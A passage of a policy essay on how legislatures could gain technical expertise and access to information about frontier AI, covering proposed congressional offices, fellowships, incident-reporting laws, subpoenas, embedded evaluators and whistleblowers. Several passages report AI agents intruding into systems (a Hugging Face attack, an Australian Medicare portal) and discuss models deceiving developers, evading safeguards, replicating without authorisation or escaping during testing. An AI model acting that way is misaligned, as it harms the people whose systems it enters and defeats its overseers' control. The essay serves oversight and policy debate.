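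The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chamber's majority party, would choose the Advisor from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from STAA. The term would be five years and renewable. The candidates would know Congress well, but an engineer who had never worked for Congress would be ineligible. Either chamber could dismiss the Advisor by its own resolution, so an Advisor who embarrassed the majority in one chamber could lose the job. The draft does not authorise a specific sum.

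No member appears to have introduced either bill. In July the commission was still advertising for sponsors in both chambers, and NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts* calls the texts "discussion drafts". They still need work, because the clause authorising STAA's funding refers to a date in a subsection that contains no date, and the 90-day deadline for appointing the Advisor refers to the paragraph on removal.

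### A new OTA

On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Sean Casten, one of the Democrats, was confident that he could judge energy technologies but said he "cannot claim the same level of expertise on cybersecurity", according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

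Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill does not specify a funding amount, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

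The *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (Takano, 2023), an earlier version of the bill, shows how such an office might work, though the new bill may differ. Any member could request a full study, which a board of legislators would review, and staff could give quick briefings without asking the board. As far as practicable, the office would do as many studies for one party as for the other. This would stop the majority party from choosing most of the topics, as it could under the old OTA.

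The 1972 law also let OTA's board issue subpoenas, and the 2023 bill did not change that power. If the 2026 bill does the same, this would be the only new body proposed here that could compel a company to hand over records. The board had equal numbers of members from each party, so a subpoena would presumably need some support from both.

The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps OTA's archive and supports the bill, says the new office would offer both quick answers and deeper studies. Its statement, *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, contrasts this with GAO's focus on existing programmes. That contrast understates the work of GAO's STAA team, which already provides both quick answers and deeper studies.

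Erica Goldman argues more persuasively in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Goldman cites research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that recipients must see advice as relevant, credible and fair, and that efforts to improve one of these qualities usually harm the others. For example, a two-week deadline makes an answer more relevant to a vote but leaves less time for outside review.

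Serving every member could also overwhelm a small office. If each of the 535 members asked one question a month, the office would receive 6,420 a year. The latest request for restarting OTA was $6 million, enough for about 21 people at GAO's average cost. Each person would have to answer about 300 questions a year, more than one every working day, which would leave no time for long studies.

### What the money would buy

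Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent of OTA would cost close to $100 million a year, Transformer reports. OTA's last budget was worth $45 million in today's money. The table shows how many staff each sum would fund at GAO's average cost per employee, which includes overheads such as computers and offices. AI specialists would probably cost more.

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Staff |
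|---|---|---|
| Restart OTA (latest request) | $6 million | 21 |
| Two technologists for each Senate committee | $11.3 million | 40 |
| Tech FUTURES Act | $13.4 million | 47 |
| OTA at its last budget, in today's money | $45 million | 159 |
| New OTA (Graves's estimate) | $100 million | 353 |

Even $100 million is a tiny share of federal spending. But Graves's figure would pay for many more people than OTA ever had, and Germany's parliamentary office has run on a small fraction of that amount. Congress could start with a smaller office and expand it if members used it.

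The 40 committee technologists would be good value. An aide can answer the chair's questions the same afternoon, and can get a security clearance if the committee handles secrets. Most importantly, paying for this expertise would also improve the committee's access to information, because the aide works for someone who can subpoena a company and can check whether the company has handed over everything.

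The drawback is that each technologist would serve one party on one committee. A new chair could replace them, and committee staff have proved easy to cut. A member who sits on none of the relevant committees would get no help.

### Fellowships

Congress gets technologists through fellowships at little cost to itself. TechCongress places computer scientists and engineers in congressional offices as advisers, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff already in government. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

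Critics say that too many of these programmes have links to the technology industry. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society. Even without orders from a funder, a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year may hesitate to ask it an awkward question. Other funding comes from foundations, which have their own aims. The Ford Foundation (2023), for example, gave TechCongress $615,000.

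Kevin Kosar sees these fellowships as broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". The Hewlett Foundation, which funds TechCongress, says the programme will have succeeded when Congress hires its own technologists and no longer needs it. A fair way to judge the programme would therefore be to count the offices that host a fellow and later pay for a technical post themselves.

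Without a fellow to advise them, members of Congress may rely on lobbyists instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes a draft bill that AI companies' lobbyists have been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A fellow with a technical background could warn a member how hard it would be to prove such a risk before anyone had used the model.

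The official proposals raise the same conflict of interest. Engineers on leave from an AI company could work in the new OTA and return to the company within a year. The Tech FUTURES draft would let fellows spend up to two years at STAA. It would bar them from disclosing commercially valuable information to the public, but it does not mention disclosure to a future employer. Congress could at least keep fellows away from matters that affect their employer, and publish who pays them.

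A fellow has no more access than the host office. Security clearances can also take months, so a one-year fellow might spend much of the term waiting for one.

### State legislatures and a British proposal

State legislators have even less help and more bills. In 2026 they introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 48 states, according to Transformer, an average of 28 per state. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, so most need another job. California's legislators have more help, as the California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit organisation, has placed scientists and engineers in the legislature for a year at a time since 2010.

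Because the states face many of the same questions, they could share an office. At GAO's average cost, each of the 50 states would pay about $113,000 a year for a shared staff of 20 specialists. The states would have to agree on who ran the office, which might be harder than finding the money.

In Britain the most important proposal is the Intelligence and Security Committee's plan to move its staff from the Cabinet Office to an independent office. The extra cost should be modest because the committee already has money for the posts, but the move would do little for the hundreds of MPs outside the committee. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers. Such a group is easier to arrange, but outside advisers cannot replace staff who can follow up an evasive answer.

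### AI as a research assistant

Legislators can now also get technical help from AI. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term, compare a bill with existing law or search thousands of pages of company documents, which is a lot of help for an office with no technical staff. The R Street Institute's *Letter To Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* argued in 2019 for hiring more aides and using technology to make each one more productive.

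Staff first need to know how to use AI tools. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit, told a House subcommittee that staff feel behind and unsure what the rules allow (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Wilson asked for $1 million for C-TECH, a six-person House office that would train members and staff to use approved AI tools. The office would be independent and non-partisan, but it would not assess technologies or serve the Senate. POPVOX already trains congressional staff and has built *StaffLink*, a free tool for junior aides (Civic Tech Field Guide), so it knows the problem well but also has a stake in this kind of solution.

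The acting Librarian of Congress, while asking for money for an AI system, said the Congressional Research Service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard today. The Service has tested AI on bill summaries for years, and thousands of bills still lack a summary. Wilson's objection is probably right for summaries, because an analyst can check a draft against the bill and correct it. The Librarian's caution makes more sense when an aide asks a chatbot about something the aide cannot check.

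The tools also create a new dependence on the companies that Congress is trying to regulate. Microsoft delivers the House's official training on its own product, Copilot, and it has little reason to teach staff when a rival's tool would do better. An aide who uses ChatGPT to draft hard questions for OpenAI sends them through OpenAI's systems. A contract can forbid OpenAI to read them, but Congress would need a way to check compliance. A chatbot's advice on AI law might also favour its maker in ways that a busy aide would miss. Putting the same question to two companies' models would reveal some of this bias, but not any that the models share.

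Wilson also proposed a $650,000 fund for eight congressional support offices to each compare at least two AI systems before committing to one, and $500,000 to speed up the House's security reviews. These reviews can take more than a year, and by then a newer model has usually replaced the one under review.

However good these tools become, legislators cannot use them to learn what a company or agency has withheld. The tools become much more useful once a committee has obtained the records, as long as someone checks the results.

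| Proposal | Expertise | Access to agencies | Access to firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech FUTURES Act | Yes, for all members | Nothing new; GAO's existing rights | Nothing new |
| Tech CONNECT Act | Some, mostly by referring questions | Yes, unless a law forbids it | No |
| New OTA | Yes, for all members | Yes, if it keeps the 1972 powers | Yes, if its board can still issue subpoenas |
| Committee technologists | Yes, for one party on one committee | Through the chair's subpoenas | Through the chair's subpoenas |
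| Fellowships | Yes, for a year or two | Only what the host office has | Only what the host office has |
| C-TECH | Only in using AI tools | No | No |
| AI research tools | Some, if staff can check the answers | No | No |
| Independent staff for Britain's intelligence committee | Some, if it hires specialists | Existing access, with less government pressure | No |

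## What should firms and agencies have to disclose?

In November 2026, a House of Commons committee wanted a document that it could not have obtained by hiring more staff. METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the public version of that study, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (formerly Business and Trade), asked for the full text.

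Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers, but accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee.

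If the committee gets the report, it will need someone to interpret it. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated that most of the acceleration came from using AI. An MP can read that without help, but may need a specialist to ask how METR measured the rate and whether it holds for vaguer tasks. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

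### Where companies' reports go

The main laws on frontier AI send companies' confidential reports to the executive. Legislators see little of them.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Companies must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks, assess its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, sets deadlines for these reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity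 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. It can alert the office to a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. But the panel works for the Commission, and the European Parliament mostly receives periodic reviews of how the AI Act is working. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model's escape during testing.

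SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for what they disclose. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. Companies submit these summaries and their incident reports confidentially through the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law.

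Officials may pass an incident report to the state legislature, but they don't have to. From January 2027 the emergency office must send legislators an annual summary of anonymised, combined incident data. Legislators will then know how many incidents there were but not which companies had them, so a committee will not know whom to call.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must issue a report every year.

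| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What legislators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Periodic reviews of the Act |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027; single reports if officials choose |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's yearly report |

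A short reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official told California legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI thought it was far from clear whether the attack triggered the California law or similar ones in New York and Illinois. OpenAI had disclosed the attack anyway, and it later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop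 new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans.

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a better list of reportable events in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It planned to ask the four companies whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour, evaded safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing. A company can observe all of these before anyone gets hurt. The law would still need to set a minimum level of seriousness, since models in testing probably evade some safeguard every day.

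Legislators also struggle to learn whether anyone is enforcing these laws. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it. The California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but the legislature that wrote the law then has to wait for a lawsuit to find out how the law is working.

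The simplest improvement would be to require the agency to send a designated committee a copy of each incident report, including the company's name, within a month. Companies would have no extra forms to fill in.

### Summoning companies

A legislature that receives no reports can still demand them, and the US Congress has the strongest powers to do so. Defying a subpoena is a crime with a penalty of up to a year in prison, but the chamber has to vote to refer the case and the Justice Department has to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, over sex trafficking. The company refused to comply. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena, and the courts made Backpage hand over documents later that year. The process took about a year even though no senator voted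 against enforcement.

The threat of a subpoena can work faster, but only if it comes from someone who could issue one. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley, a member of the Republican majority, wrote to OpenAI about a planned subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face attack and asked it to answer 16 questions by 1 October.

Lying to Congress can bring up to five years in prison, though again only if the executive prosecutes. The British House of Commons relies mostly on embarrassment. In 2016 it formally admonished two former News of the World executives for misleading a committee about phone hacking, but imposed no other punishment. It has not fined anyone since 1666. Its committees can summon people who are in Britain, but they cannot compel members of either House to attend. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance*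 (2026) shows that when four AI companies testified on 13 October, Anthropic's witness was a member of the House of Lords, who therefore attended voluntarily.

Companies can refuse a legislature's request even more easily from abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October, but neither came. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, reported that both companies blamed the short notice, as the invitation had arrived only the week before, and that Anthropic asked for another date. Five days after the Canberra date, OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to a different committee in Sydney, which had not asked for either chief executive.

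The short notice was a fair excuse, but OpenAI could still choose which committee to face and whom to send. Under Australian law, the Senate can fine a person A$5,000 or a company A$25,000 for contempt, or imprison a person for up to six months. But it has no practical way to enforce a summons in San Francisco, and a fine of A$25,000 is too small to worry OpenAI.

Foreign parliaments have more power over a company's right to sell in their country. The AI Act already requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there to deal with the AI Office. A parliament could also require companies to answer its committees, with fines in proportion to local sales. That would be worth doing in a large market, but companies might respond to a small country by releasing their models there later.

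### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, much as it does for its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models' behaviour or inner workings. These organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

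These evaluators can tell legislators things that a company's own report does not. In August Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from automating its research. METR saw a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A committee could ask Anthropic about that disagreement. Evaluators can also testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*.

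They are still a weak substitute for a committee's own access, because the company decides whether to let them in and how much they may publish. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. After OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if a manufacturer set such limits on an air crash investigation. Fortune (2026), which quoted Wildeford, concluded that a regulator needs the power to compel evidence.

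Payment is another problem. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is a non-profit that raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should find it easier than Accenture to publish something that upsets a company, but it could still lose its place inside that company.

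Researchers also do not yet have a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An evaluator's conclusion is therefore largely a judgement, and other researchers cannot test it without seeing the evidence. This makes Anthropic's redactions a bigger problem than they would be in an audit of company accounts, where outsiders at least know the method.

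METR has partly dealt with this by listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Every evaluator should have to do the same, because a committee can then ask for a specific item. The US Congress could also subpoena METR, since a private confidentiality agreement does not override a subpoena. But if committees did that often, companies would probably show evaluators less. A law that let evaluators brief a designated committee in confidence would be safer, because companies would know the terms before they gave evaluators access.

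### Employees who go to legislators

Current and former employees sometimes know what to ask for when nobody in a legislature does. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used this well on 13 October. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left, then immediately put their evidence to a panel from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Hearings like this cost almost nothing, and the companies have to respond to specific claims. But former employees' knowledge of a lab goes out of date, and current employees risk their jobs by speaking.

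The law protects few of those who take that risk by going to a legislator. SB 53 covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have no protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 protects reports to managers, the state attorney general and federal authorities, but it does not mention the state legislature. Another California law protects employees who testify to a public inquiry about illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

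The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI workers who tell members of Congress about dangers, even if no law has been broken. It does not appear to have passed. In Britain, workers may report some kinds of wrongdoing to MPs, but those categories were set before frontier AI existed.

Security service staff have a narrower route to legislators. In the United States they can take an urgent concern to the congressional intelligence committees, but they normally have to go through an inspector general and must follow official instructions on how to contact the committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from the committees a complaint about President Trump's call to Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found the complaint urgent and credible. British intelligence officers who take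 secrets to an MP without permission can be prosecuted, and the law gives them no public interest defence. Both countries could let these employees go directly to a security-cleared lawyer who works for the oversight committee.

### Secrets, costs and unread reports

Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is reasonable. A training method that doubles a company's rate of progress would be very valuable to a competitor, and publishing it could also speed up the AI race that worries many of the people asking for disclosure. Giving it to politicians in confidence carries some risk too. A company cannot sue an MP for reading a secret document aloud in Parliament. In 2018 Lord Hain used parliamentary privilege to name a businessman whose identity a court had ordered the press to keep secret.

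Every extra copy also gives hackers another target. Attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, although METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. Legislatures are not obviously safer. The US Congressional Budget Office disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had got into its network.

Tiered disclosure can reduce both risks by giving different readers different amounts of detail. One version might look like this:

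| Who can see it | From firms | From agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Safety frameworks, number and type of incidents, reasons for each redaction | Unclassified rules, results of model tests, number of requests to pause or change a model |
| Committee members and cleared staff | Incident reports, evaluators' reports without redactions | The date, reason and legal basis of each request |
| Cleared technical staff, in a secure room | Logs, training methods, details of security flaws | Classified test data |

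A committee's technologist could read the original in the secure room, without taking away a copy, and tell members whether it supports what the company said. Members of the European Parliament accepted similar conditions during trade talks with the United States in the 2010s, when they read confidential negotiating texts in a guarded reading room. The law would need to require the committee's staff to keep company secrets, since an ordinary security clearance covers only government secrets, and bar them from joining a competitor for about a year.

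The company should not make the final decision on a document's tier, because it will be tempted to call anything embarrassing a trade secret. SB 53 is a useful starting point, since it requires a company that redacts its published safety documents to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the originals for five years. If a committee's technologist could inspect those originals, companies would have more reason to redact sparingly. Agencies need the same check, since they can just as easily overclassify.

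Tiered disclosure will not resolve Cotra's objection, because scientists without access to the confidential tiers still cannot test the evidence in them. Those tiers should therefore hold only what would help a competitor or an attacker, and committees should press companies to publish the rest.

Compliance would cost the largest companies little, since they already write many of these documents for their own use. The more serious complaint is that nobody will read them, but one specialist could. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and even an admirer, the blogger thezvi, sounded weary in *Anthropic Risk Report* at the prospect of another every so often. If five companies each produced two reports of that length a year, a specialist who spent five minutes on each page could read all 1,860 pages in 155 hours, or about four working weeks. A committee with one technologist would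 still have most of the year left to ask questions about them.
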